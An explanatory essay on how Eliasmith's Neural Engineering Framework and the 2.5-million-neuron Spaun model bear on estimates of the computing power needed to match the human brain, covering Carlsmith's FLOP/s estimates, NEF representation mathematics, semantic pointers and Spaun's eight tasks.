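# What Eliasmith's Neural Engineering Framework and Spaun Show About the Compute Needed for Cognition

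## How the brain's computing power is estimated, and where Eliasmith's work comes in

People who estimate the human brain's computing power want to know how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does, given the right software. They usually count in floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. They write large quantities in shorthand, so 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, or a million billion.

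Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, wanted to explain how the activity of neurons produces behaviour. In 2003 he and Charles Anderson published *Neural Engineering*, which set out the Neural Engineering Framework (NEF), a method for deriving the connection strengths that make groups of simulated neurons compute a chosen function. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012), Eliasmith and six colleagues presented Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network), a brain model of 2.5 million simulated neurons that performs eight different tasks. He explained the model at length in *How to Build a Brain* (2013). Eliasmith did not build the NEF or Spaun to estimate the brain's computing power, but they bear on such estimates because most of them rest on the assumption that a computer can replace real neurons with very simple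 imitations and still perform the brain's functions.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised to send and receive electrical and chemical signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries signals away. Incoming signals raise or lower the small voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief, all-or-nothing pulse called a spike along the axon. The axon ends at junctions with other neurons, called synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the receiving cell's voltage. The typical size of that shift is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of these changes.

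An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Each has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 1e14 to 1e15. The synapse count is less certain than the neuron count because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

The average firing rate of neurons is harder to estimate. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second for a while, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain an average of about 100, which several older estimates of its computing power assumed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites the neuroscientist Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Lennie estimated the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings often give higher rates,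 but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

### The mechanistic method

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted to forecast when AI systems would be able to do what people do. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the brain's computing power. The first scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina. The second uses the brain's energy use and the physical limits on computation to calculate an upper limit. The third, which he treats only briefly, starts from how much information the brain can move around. He puts most weight on the fourth, the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough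 detail to reproduce its performance.

The reasoning behind it goes like this. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals which that cell sends to others. A model that takes in the same signals as the cell and sends out the same ones can therefore stand in for it, however much of the cell's chemistry the modeller has left out. Replace every relevant cell in this way and the result should perform as the brain does. The cost of the signalling then follows from counting spikes through synapses, that is, arrivals of one spike at one synapse:

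1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes the simplest model of a synapse, in which the computer responds to a spike with one addition, adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real synapse, the effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs for that alone. Carlsmith set the high figure at 100 FLOPs to cover this and some things he might have missed.

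The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation typically updates every neuron at every time step, often a thousand times per second, whether or not anything has happened. The compute needed depends on the neuron model. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind Eliasmith used in Spaun, sums its input, loses charge over time and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Integrate-and-fire models take around 5 to 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. A somewhat richer model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich takes 13, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for a brain of 100 billion neurons. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the separate currents of ions through the membrane, takes about 1,200, or 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than necessary and uses it as his upper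 end. For learning, he allows another 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, and he doubts that the brain's slower chemical signals or its non-neuronal cells add much. To the nearest power of ten, the total stays between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

Two of the choices could raise the estimate substantially. If a simulation had to update every synapse every millisecond, including silent ones, it would perform 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, and that number would then have to be multiplied by the FLOPs per update. Real neurons may also be more complicated than any of these models. In 2020, a group led by David Beniaguev needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to mimic a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the result suggestive but gives it limited weight, because it came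 from one unpublished study and Beniaguev's group thought a smaller network might work as well.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of the work, Carlsmith (2020) also lists reasons for a lower estimate, including noise and redundancy among neurons, which suggest that modelling each one separately may be wasteful. He finds the arguments for lower estimates somewhat stronger than those for higher ones.

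Overall, he concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. These are degrees of belief, and he says the science is far from settled. For scale, a single V100 graphics chip, which cost around $10,000 in 2020, could perform about 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4e17.

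A count of the brain's signalling can show that a certain amount of computation is enough, but the minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you have only one old bridge to look at. By counting its bricks, you can learn that 100,000, say, are enough, but not how few would do, because the old builders may have been wasteful. The estimate also covers only arithmetic. A real machine needs enough memory and fast enough access to it, and someone has to find the software, which may be by far the hardest part.

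### What the calculation takes for granted

The argument from signalling is right that a perfect stand-in for every cell would be enough. But nobody has shown that the low-compute neuron models in the calculation are good enough stand-ins, and Carlsmith found no consensus among neuroscientists on whether they are. Some start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the cell's biochemistry and want evidence before leaving any of it out.

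Most tests of neuron models use one cell at a time. An experimenter injects a fluctuating current into a neuron in a dish, feeds the same current to a model, and compares the spikes. In one review that Carlsmith cites, simplified models reproduced between 60 and 82 percent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Whether 82 percent is good depends on what the cell contributes to the animal's behaviour, which nobody knows for most cells. Carlsmith compares this to human conversation, where one could predict a lot about the sounds, volume and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Injecting current straight into the cell body also skips any processing in the dendrites.

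A better test would be to simulate a complete nervous system and see whether it behaves like the real one. The obvious candidate is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith was writing in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

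Artificial neural networks, the basis of modern AI, give some support to the simple view. Each unit sums its weighted inputs, applies a simple function and passes on the result, and networks of these units perform very complex tasks. But the units exchange numbers, whereas neurons exchange spikes, and as Carlsmith notes, the networks' success is compatible with biological neurons doing something very different. The evidence did not yet include a network of simple *spiking* neurons, arranged at least roughly like a brain, that did recognisably cognitive work.

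### Simulations built for size

The large simulations of the brain from the 2000s did not fill this gap, even though several of them used far more neurons than Spaun.

The largest simulation by neuron count was Izhikevich's, finished in October 2005, with 100 billion neurons and almost 1e15 synapses, the size of a human brain. According to the note on his website, *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, one second of simulated activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. Fifty days is 4.3 million seconds, so running the simulation in real time would have taken well over 100 million such processors. According to Carlsmith, storing the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so he regenerated the model's anatomy at every time step.

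In that one second, the model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings of real brains, and groups of its neurons switched together between active and quiet states. Izhikevich did not report the model performing any task. In Xconomy's *Reverse Engineering the Mind with Brain Corp. CEO Eugene Izhikevich* (2013), he said that an expert could not tell his model neuron from a real one given the same stimulus. Even if he is right about single neurons, that does not show what 100 billion of them can do together.

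IBM ran simulations of the same kind. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) described one with about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, running on 147,456 processors. A billion is little more than 1 percent of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so the 4.5 percent in the title cannot be a share of all its neurons. A later IBM simulation had 65 billion neurons and a wiring plan based on the macaque monkey's brain. In Japan, RIKEN (2013) announced a simulation of about 1 percent of the human brain's network on the K computer, and stressed what the researchers had learned about designing future simulation software. The Blue Brain Project, under the neuroscientist Henry Markram, simulated only about a million neurons, but used its computing power to give them realistic shapes, positions and patterns of connection.

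These projects help estimate brain compute because they record the processors, memory and time needed to run a given number of neurons at a given level of detail. They provide little evidence about whether that level is the right one. Their lack of behaviour is not evidence against simple neurons, because even a network of lifelike neurons performs a task only if its connections suit that task. Reproducing the brain's connection statistics does not make the connections suit any particular task.

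Eliasmith made this criticism himself. In *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* (2014), he complained that the models from IBM and from the Human Brain Project, Markram's later and larger project, showed no interesting perceptual, motor or cognitive behaviour, which made them hard to compare with much of what is known about the brain. Eliasmith had a rival model to promote, Spaun, but the philosopher Matteo Colombo, who had no part in building any of these models, reached a similar view. In *Why build a virtual brain?* (2016), Colombo argued that most large simulations could at best fit existing biophysical data, and that their builders mainly learned about the performance of their computers. He made an exception for Spaun, which he thought had opened "a promising path" from neurons to cognition.

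Eliasmith and his colleagues started from behaviour, choosing the connection weights so that the network would carry out the computations its tasks call for. Spaun receives images of handwritten or typed characters and draws its answers with a simulated arm, so an observer can mark them right or wrong, as with a human subject. The model therefore links a known number of neurons, of a known and very simple type, to a specific list of tasks they can perform, which none of the larger simulations did. The list is short compared with what a person can do, and the model has about one neuron for every 34,000 in a human brain. Rasmussen and Eliasmith (2013), in *Modeling brain function*, acknowledged that such efforts still fell short of modelling the whole brain, a goal they called distant but achievable.

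## The theory: how many neurons a computation needs

In the NEF, the modeller chooses what quantity a group of neurons represents and what the network should do with it. The framework then gives the connection weights and the accuracy to expect from a given number of neurons. Its three principles are representation, transformation and dynamics.

### Representing a value

*Representation in populations of neurons*, a chapter of Eliasmith and Anderson's *Neural Engineering* (2003), explains representation using the circuit that holds the eyes in position. About a thousand neurons in the human brainstem encode how far the eyes point to the left or right. Some fire faster the further the eyes turn right, and others the further the eyes turn left. The neurons also differ in threshold and sensitivity. Together they encode the angle reliably, which no single neuron does.

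Call the value x. It can be one number, like the eye's angle, or a vector, which is a list of D numbers (D is its dimension). The firing rate of neuron i is

a_i(x) = G_i[α_i (e_i · x) + b_i]

The encoder e_i is a vector of length one that points in the direction the neuron responds to most strongly. The dot product e_i · x multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, so it is largest when x points the same way as the encoder. The gain α_i sets the neuron's sensitivity, and b_i is a constant background current. The response function G_i turns the total input current into a firing rate. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the rate is zero up to a threshold current and then rises along a curve. In the eye circuit, x is one number, so each encoder is +1 or −1.

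To read the value back, one multiplies each neuron's rate by its decoder d_i and adds up the results over all N neurons:

x̂ = a_1(x) d_1 + a_2(x) d_2 + … + a_N(x) d_N

The modeller picks the decoders that minimise the average squared difference between x and the estimate x̂ over the range of x. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer solves in one step, without the long trial-and-error training that artificial neural networks need.

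Real neurons are noisy, so Eliasmith and Anderson add a random disturbance to every firing rate, with variance σ². The mean squared error then has two parts:

error = distortion + σ² (d_1² + d_2² + … + d_N²)

Distortion is the error that would remain with perfectly reliable neurons, because a sum of curved responses never matches x exactly. In simulations, it falls as 1/N². The error from noise falls only as 1/N. If the number of neurons doubles, each decoder can be half as large and its square a quarter as large, but there are twice as many squares to add, so the total halves. With 10 percent noise in each neuron, the error from noise is larger than distortion once the population has more than about 10 neurons.

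Small gains in precision therefore take many more neurons. Eliasmith and Anderson estimate that about 100 neurons represent a number with a typical (root-mean-square) error of around 1 percent. The squared error falls as 1/N, where N is the number of neurons, so the typical error falls as 1/√N. Halving it to 0.5 percent takes four times as many neurons, or 400, and cutting it to 0.1 percent takes 10,000. In a digital computer, each extra bit doubles the precision. According to Waterloo lecture notes on the method, titled *Representation in populations of neurons*, 7 bits match the precision of 100 neurons.

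*Biologically Plausible, Human-scale Knowledge Representation* (Crawford, Gingerich and Eliasmith, 2013) cites the 2003 book for the claim that root-mean-square error falls as 1/N, which would mean that 200 neurons are enough to halve it. That is true of distortion but not of noise, which matters more in all but the smallest populations. In a notebook where Eliasmith measured the error for populations of different sizes, each doubling from 64 neurons upwards roughly halved the mean squared error, which supports the book over the 2013 paper.

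The figure of 100 neurons is also somewhat low. Eliasmith's fitted curves in the notebook imply that 100 neurons represent a number to within about 3 percent of its maximum, and that getting within 1 percent takes more than 700. These calculations use average firing rates, whereas a receiving neuron gets separate spikes and smooths them over a few milliseconds. Nicola, Tripp and Scott (2016), in *Obtaining Arbitrary Prescribed Mean Field Dynamics for Recurrently Coupled Networks*, found that 100 neurons approximate many functions well in calculations with rates, but that spiking simulations need hundreds or even thousands. The scaling also assumes that each neuron's noise is independent of the others', since adding neurons doesn't average away shared noise.

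### Computing with connections

The same trick makes a population compute. Suppose population A represents x, and population B should represent some function of it, f(x). The modeller solves the least-squares problem again with f(x) as the target in place of x, which gives a different set of decoders for the same neurons. Each neuron j in B should receive the current α_j (e_j · f(x)) plus its background current. Replacing f(x) with its decoded estimate gives the weight of the connection from neuron i in A to neuron j in B:

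w_ij = α_j (e_j · d_i)

Here d_i is neuron i's decoder for f. Each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs, and the curved responses of many different neurons combine to approximate f, so no single neuron has to multiply or square anything.

The number of neurons a computation needs depends on the function and the accuracy required. In a notebook, Eliasmith predicts that squaring a number between −1 and 1 with a mean squared error of 0.001 takes about 249 neurons. When he built a population of that size, the error was about half the target. Even for the same function and accuracy, the number of neurons needed also depends on the population's design. In *Precise multiplications with the NEF*, Gosmann multiplied two numbers more accurately by pointing the encoders along the diagonals instead of in random directions.

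High dimensions can be a much bigger problem. Dumont, Stöckel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Biologically-Based Computation* that a population must contain neurons tuned to all the directions in the space it represents, and that the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension unless the space has some special structure.

### Memory and change over time

Dynamics covers networks whose state changes over time, including those that remember. In the simplest model of a synapse, each spike causes a current that decays exponentially with a time constant τ. A signal x that passes through such a synapse follows the equation

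τ dx/dt = −x + input

Suppose the modeller wants the population to follow dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is a signal from outside and A and B are matrices that say how the state and the signal change x. Connect the population to itself so that it feeds back A′x, and let the outside signal arrive as B′u. Then dx/dt = (A′x + B′u − x)/τ, which matches the desired equation if

A′ = τA + I and B′ = τB

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Nicola and colleagues derive the general version, in which the feedback for any desired dynamics F(x) must compute x + τF(x).

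In a memory, A is zero, so x stays constant when there is no input. To hold x constant, the population must send itself exactly the value it holds. If the feedback returns only 99 percent of that value, the memory fades with a time constant of 100τ, which is 10 seconds for a slow synapse (τ = 100 milliseconds) and half a second for a fast one (τ = 5 milliseconds). A longer-lasting memory needs slower synapses or more accurate feedback, and more accurate feedback takes more neurons.

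### Why synapses and multiplications differ

Suppose one population of 1,000 neurons sends a 10-dimensional vector to another population of 1,000. If every neuron in the first connects to every neuron in the second, there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights, and a computer that uses all of them does a million multiplications at each time step. But each weight is a product of a decoder and an encoder, so the computer can first decode the 10 numbers from the first population (1,000 × 10 = 10,000 multiplications) and then encode them for the second (another 10,000). This gives the same result with 20,000 multiplications instead of a million.

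This shortcut is known as factoring the weights. *An efficient SpiNNaker implementation of the Neural Engineering Framework* (2015) reports that it cut memory use by around 90 percent on SpiNNaker, a computer built from many small processors to simulate spiking neurons. In some cases it also let one processor core simulate 2,000 neurons, twice the number SpiNNaker's designers had aimed for.

The reduction in arithmetic is less certain, because many simulators do no work for a synapse until a spike arrives. With full weights, each spike requires 1,000 additions, one for each receiving neuron. With factored weights, according to *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021), each time step requires one multiplication per neuron per dimension for the encoding, plus one addition per dimension for every neuron that fired. If the 1,000 neurons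 average 50 spikes per second, 50 of them fire in each one-millisecond time step, which requires 50,000 operations with full weights and 10,500 with factored ones. At 1 spike per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's average, full weights require 1,000 operations and factored weights require 10,010, about ten times as many. The two methods require about the same number of operations at 10 spikes per second.

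Factoring also works only if the connections carry few numbers. A contributor to *How to use Gabor filters*, a thread on the forum for the Waterloo group's Nengo software, notes that factoring sacrifices some representational power. A million freely chosen weights can do things that no 10-dimensional message can. Whether the brain's wiring is simple enough to factor is an empirical question.

### Concepts as vectors

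Much of cognition involves structured ideas, which are harder to express as numbers than eye position or arm movement. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words, so a network that only added the vectors for the three words could not tell the sentences apart. To do that, a network also has to record each word's role, which researchers call binding.

Eliasmith's solution uses semantic pointers. A semantic pointer is a vector that stands for a concept or structure in compressed form and can be partly unpacked again. To bind two vectors, the network computes their circular convolution, written ⊛, an operation that the computer scientist Tony Plate had proposed for this purpose. For vectors a and b with three entries each, the result c is

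c_1 = a_1b_1 + a_2b_3 + a_3b_2
c_2 = a_1b_2 + a_2b_1 + a_3b_3
c_3 = a_1b_3 + a_2b_2 + a_3b_1

Binding multiplies every entry of a by every entry of b, then adds the nine products in groups to give three numbers. The result is as long as the originals, so the network can bind it again without more neurons.

Crawford and colleagues give the example

dog = isA ⊛ canine + partOf ⊛ pack

To look up what a dog is, the network binds this vector with an approximate inverse of isA, which consists of the same numbers in a different order. The result is the vector for canine plus some noise. A "clean-up memory" compares this noisy vector with all the stored vectors and returns the best match.

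Circular convolution also avoids the exponential growth that Dumont and colleagues describe. Ordinary weighted connections can perform a Fourier transform, which reduces the convolution to separate multiplications of two numbers. A small population of neurons can do each multiplication.

In *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, Stewart and Eliasmith use Plate's formula to estimate that a vector needs about 3,500 dimensions to hold up to 100 bound terms from a 50,000-word vocabulary with 99 percent accuracy. At 100 neurons per dimension, that is 350,000 neurons, which would occupy around 2 square millimetres of cortex. They say a network to bind the vectors needs five times as many neurons, which would be 1.75 million, but they give a total of about 1.4 million. The same network can bind any pair of vectors, so it doesn't have to grow with the vocabulary. They warn that noisy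 neurons and less random vectors would probably require more dimensions. An earlier model by Eliasmith, which solved a logic puzzle with cards, used over 20,000 neurons. On average, it could lose a third of the neurons representing the rules before it failed.

### Encoding a dictionary

Crawford and colleagues tested the approach at the scale of a human vocabulary. They used WordNet, a hand-built database of English that links 117,659 concepts by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is part of". They gave each concept a random 512-dimensional vector as its label and a semantic pointer that encoded its relations to other concepts. Given a pointer and a relation, the network had 100 milliseconds of simulated time to produce the pointer of the related concept.

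The model has 2,506,980 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which by the paper's estimate would fill 14.7 square millimetres of cortex. It is a separate model from Spaun, though the two have similar numbers of neurons. About 94 percent of the neurons are in the clean-up memory, which has 20 for each concept. Binding uses only 51,400, or about 100 per dimension.

The network was correct in all 2,000 trials of single relations. It was correct 95.5 percent of the time on a task that involved following a chain of "is a kind of" links to determine whether one concept falls under another. Errors could build up in this task because each output became the next input. The network identified which concept filled a given role in a simple artificial sentence with 99.6 percent accuracy.

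These results are good evidence that a few million simple spiking neurons can store and retrieve structured knowledge on this scale. They don't show that the network could learn the knowledge, because Crawford and colleagues calculated the weights in advance. *Efficient SpiNNaker simulation of a heteroassociative memory using the Neural Engineering Framework* later described a spiking memory that can learn a human-scale semantic network. Crawford and colleagues also left out the control of what the WordNet model looks up and when, and their sentences were only sets of concepts assigned to up to six roles.

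### The rival schemes

Stewart and Eliasmith argue that other ways of binding concepts would take far too many neurons. They compared circular convolution with three of them:

| Scheme | How it binds | Assumptions | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (Hummel and Holyoak) | A separate group of neurons for each proposition | 4,000 nouns, 2,000 verbs | Over 30 billion groups |
| Neural blackboard (van der Velde and de Kamps) | Temporary links between words and a fixed set of slots | 50,000 words, 20 slots per word type, 100 neurons per group | 800 million neurons |
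| Tensor products (Smolensky) | All products of the entries of two vectors, kept separately | 3,500 dimensions, 100 neurons per dimension | 1.2 billion neurons |
| Circular convolution (Plate) | The same products, summed into a vector of the original length | 3,500 dimensions, 100 neurons per dimension | 350,000 neurons |

Even with only three neurons per group, LISA would need more neurons than the brain has. But these estimates come from advocates of one of the four schemes and depend heavily on their assumptions. LISA's total is so large because Stewart and Eliasmith give every possible sentence of the form "noun verbs noun" its own group in advance. The brain would need far fewer neurons if it could recruit spare groups as new sentences came along. Stewart and Eliasmith argue that it can't, because synapses can't change enough in the few seconds it takes to read a sentence. Their case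 against LISA therefore depends on the speed of learning as much as on the neuron count.

The comparison with tensor products isn't like for like either. Stewart and Eliasmith took the 3,500 dimensions from Plate's formula for circular convolution, which needs long vectors because it loses information. In their own simulations, 20 dimensions were enough for tensor products to recover the parts of a simple sentence with 95 percent accuracy from a vocabulary of 25,000. At that size, a product of three vectors has only 8,000 entries, or 800,000 neurons at 100 each. Tensor products grow exponentially with the depth of nesting, so the objection still holds for complex sentences, but the table's gap of more than a thousandfold is exaggerated. For the neural blackboard, Stewart and Eliasmith's 800 million neurons correspond to about 50 square centimetres of cortex, while Crawford and colleagues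 estimate that the same scheme needs about 480 square centimetres for a vocabulary of 60,000 words.

Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that no neural system could achieve the compositionality of human thought and language if it bound concepts by multiplication. Leonidas Doumas helped develop a rival model, DORA, which is a successor to LISA. They are writing about tensor products, but circular convolution also uses multiplication. Their argument doesn't dispute Stewart and Eliasmith's neuron counts, but if it is right, those counts are for the wrong function.

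### What the modeller has to supply

The NEF can't rule out that possibility, because it takes the function as given. *An introduction to brain building*, a draft chapter of Eliasmith's *How to Build a Brain*, compares the NEF to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a particular chip. A compiler doesn't determine what the program does, and the NEF is likewise "about how brains compute, not what they compute".

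The theory alone isn't enough to calculate how many neurons cognition needs. At 100 neurons per number, the brain's 86 billion neurons could represent 860 million numbers at once, but the theory doesn't determine how many numbers thinking requires or how precise they must be. The neuron count rises with the square of the precision, so an error of a factor of three in the precision changes the estimate ninefold.

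The counts aren't minimums, even for a specified function. Dumont and colleagues acknowledge that NEF modellers decide for themselves how to divide a task into parts, and that a poor division gives a poor model. A network trained on the whole task might need fewer neurons, and a computer that doesn't have to imitate neurons might need far less arithmetic. In the WordNet model, comparing the input with every stored label takes about 60 million multiplications per time step, or 6 billion per question. An ordinary program could look up the same fact in a table with a few operations.

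Estimating how much compute cognition needs requires a hypothesis about what the brain computes. Eliasmith proposes the semantic pointer architecture, in which the parts of the brain exchange and transform semantic pointers, and he built the Spaun model to test it.

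## The working model: what Spaun does with 2.5 million neurons

Spaun's only input is a series of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten or typed characters. Each image appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. Spaun's only output is the movement of a simulated arm, with mass, length and inertia, that draws the answers. To start a task, the experimenter shows the letter A and a digit from 0 to 7. Nobody adjusts the model between tasks.

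### The parts of the model

The model's 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons have about 8 billion connections, or roughly 3,000 per neuron, which is within the normal range for real neurons. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith says the neurons represent about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas that researchers distinguish in the brain. The synapses imitate four of the tens or hundreds of neurotransmitters that real brains use. He and his colleagues chose areas that would give the model varied abilities without making the simulation too large to run.

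Three parts of the model are hierarchies, chains of populations that compress or expand information step by step. The visual hierarchy runs from the primary visual cortex to the inferior temporal cortex and reduces the 784 pixel values of an image to a semantic pointer of 50 numbers. The motor hierarchy expands a brief description of a pen stroke into commands for the arm. The third hierarchy, working memory, compresses a list of items into one vector.

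Five subsystems lie between them. They turn visual patterns into concepts, work out relations between inputs, evaluate rewards, unpack items from memory and prepare movements. None is specific to one task. Spaun's model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, controls which subsystems exchange information at any moment but doesn't calculate answers itself. It monitors the state of the cortex and opens or closes the routes through it, so the same circuits can serve different tasks.

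### From image to drawing

List memory shows how the parts work together. The experimenter shows A3, then the digits 4, 3, 2 and 6, then a question mark. A3 makes the basal ganglia switch the network into a storage state. The visual hierarchy compresses the image of the 4 into a pointer that describes its appearance, and the next subsystem maps this to the pointer for the concept FOUR, which is the same whatever the handwriting. The network then binds FOUR to a vector for the first position, P1, and adds the result to working memory. After four digits, the memory is

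FOUR ⊛ P1 + THREE ⊛ P2 + TWO ⊛ P3 + SIX ⊛ P4

The memory stays the same length, so a longer list takes no extra neurons. But each new item makes the others harder to recover, and the whole memory fades with time.

When the question mark appears, the basal ganglia reroute information through the cortex for recall. The network unbinds P1 from the memory, which gives a noisy version of FOUR, and maps it to the motor command for drawing a 4. The motor hierarchy turns the command into a path for the hand and then into forces at the arm's joints. The network repeats this for each remaining position in the list.

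### The eight tasks and how well Spaun does them

Eliasmith and his colleagues tested the same model on all eight tasks:

| Code | Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy drawing | Draw a handwritten digit in the same style | Sample drawings, no score |
| A1 | Image recognition | Identify a handwritten digit and draw it in Spaun's own style | 94% correct; people about 98% |
| A2 | Reinforcement learning | Find which of three options pays best as the odds change | Choices resemble those of rats |
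| A3 | List memory | Reproduce 4 3 2 6 | 17 of 22 human averages within the model's 95% interval |
| A4 | Counting | Start at 3, count on 4, draw 7 | Response times resemble people's |
| A5 | Question answering | Draw the second digit of 0 1 5 8 7 3 | A prediction about errors, not yet tested on people |
| A6 | Rapid variable creation | 0014 → 14, 0094 → 94, 0074 → ? | First neural architecture to solve the task |
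| A7 | Fluid reasoning | 1, 11, 111; 4, 44, 444; 5, 55, ? | 88% after adjustment; people 89% |

The images in the recognition test were new to the model and came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The human score comes from a study of a different collection, so the gap of four percentage points is approximate.

To test list memory, the team generated 40 instances of Spaun with randomly varied neurons and treated them like a group of human subjects. The lists had four, five, six or seven digits, which gives 22 positions, each with a human average for comparison. If the model matched people exactly, about one of these averages would fall outside the model's 95 percent interval by chance, or somewhat more because the human averages are also uncertain. Five did, so the match is good but not perfect. Like people, the model remembers the beginning and end of a list better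 than the middle.

The fluid reasoning task imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern. Spaun holds successive items in two memory areas, works out the relation between them and applies it to the last item. It stores the relation as neural activity, without changing any connection weights. Spaun scored 88 percent and people scored 89 percent, but the human figure covers only the 5 of the test's 36 problems that require just this kind of induction. Spaun's figure is also "match-adjusted", so it isn't simply the share of problems for which it drew the right answer. Eliasmith's statement in *Building a Behaving Brain* that Spaun does about as well as a person of average intelligence is therefore too generous. His laboratory later built a separate model that takes the full test.

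In the counting task, Spaun takes about as long per count as people do, and its response times, like people's, vary more for longer counts. These timings depend on the rates at which the effects of the four neurotransmitters fade. The team took those rates from experiments on real synapses and didn't tune them to fit the results.

The team also listed many limits. Spaun can't learn a completely new task. It has few concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9, and it can't move its eye or shift its attention. Many brain areas are missing, and those included have too few neurons and do only part of what the real areas do. The model also explains little about how a brain develops from birth.

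### Whether simple neurons are good enough

Henry Markram, who led the far more detailed Blue Brain simulation, told Science News that Spaun "is not a brain model" (*Simulated brain mimics human quirks*, 2012). He argued that a design without important properties of real neurons was unlikely to reveal anything about how the brain works. Christian Machens, a computational neuroscientist in Lisbon, said Spaun differed from other attempts because it actually did something. He called it a breakthrough in the sense that it captured what was known about the brain so far.

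In 2014, Eliasmith and a co-author argued that modellers should tie large models to behaviour and be able to vary their level of detail, instead of insisting on one correct level. When Markram's group published a detailed model of a piece of rat cortex, Eliasmith told Scientific American that its complexity "far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured".

In *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (2015), the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski compared the two projects and sided with Eliasmith on the principle that an explanation needs only the details that make a difference to what it explains. He argued that Spaun has a clear target, the ability to switch quickly between tasks. But he pointed out that no available brain data could directly test whether Spaun's overall architecture is right. Matching human answers, and even human mistakes, would not show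 that it is, because two systems can produce the same behavior by different means.

Researchers can partly test Markram's criticism by adding the missing detail to Spaun. In *BioSpaun*, Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) replaced some of Spaun's neurons with a detailed model of a pyramidal cell. Each of these cells has nine types of ion channel and 20 compartments, which represent the cell body and different parts of the dendrites.

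They first tried the detailed cells in a small circuit in which 200 neurons passed a changing number to 50 others. The typical error was 0.1 with simple neurons throughout and 0.21 with detailed cells as the 50 receivers. They then put the detailed cells into Spaun's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of its visual system, and accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at 94 percent. They also tried the detailed cells in the part of the frontal cortex that keeps track of the current task, and again saw no difference in performance.

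The detailed cells let the team run a new kind of experiment, simulating the effects of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to fire. Blocking half of these channels in the visual area barely affected digit recognition, but blocking 72 percent reduced it to chance. In the frontal area, blocking only about 20 percent made the network lose track of its task. It often gave no answer when counting, and in the list task it did no better than chance after the first two items. The team had not tested these predictions in living brains.

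BioSpaun is good evidence that Spaun's abilities don't depend on its neurons being unrealistically simple, but weaker evidence that real neurons do nothing more than simple ones. Eliasmith and his colleagues replaced simple neurons with detailed ones in only two areas, and they adjusted the synapses along the dendrites so that each incoming spike would have roughly its usual effect at the cell body. The detailed cells therefore served as somewhat noisy substitutes for simple ones. If real dendrites perform computations that would otherwise take many simple neurons, this design would not have made use of them.

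### What the designers supplied

Much of Spaun's apparent intelligence came from its designers. They decided which operations each task needs, which circuits perform them and when the basal ganglia should switch between them. They calculated most of the connection weights with the NEF's optimisation method. Weights change through experience only in the reinforcement learning task, where the model adjusts its choices based on rewards. The team says that a biologically plausible learning rule could produce the other weights, but that optimisation is more efficient.

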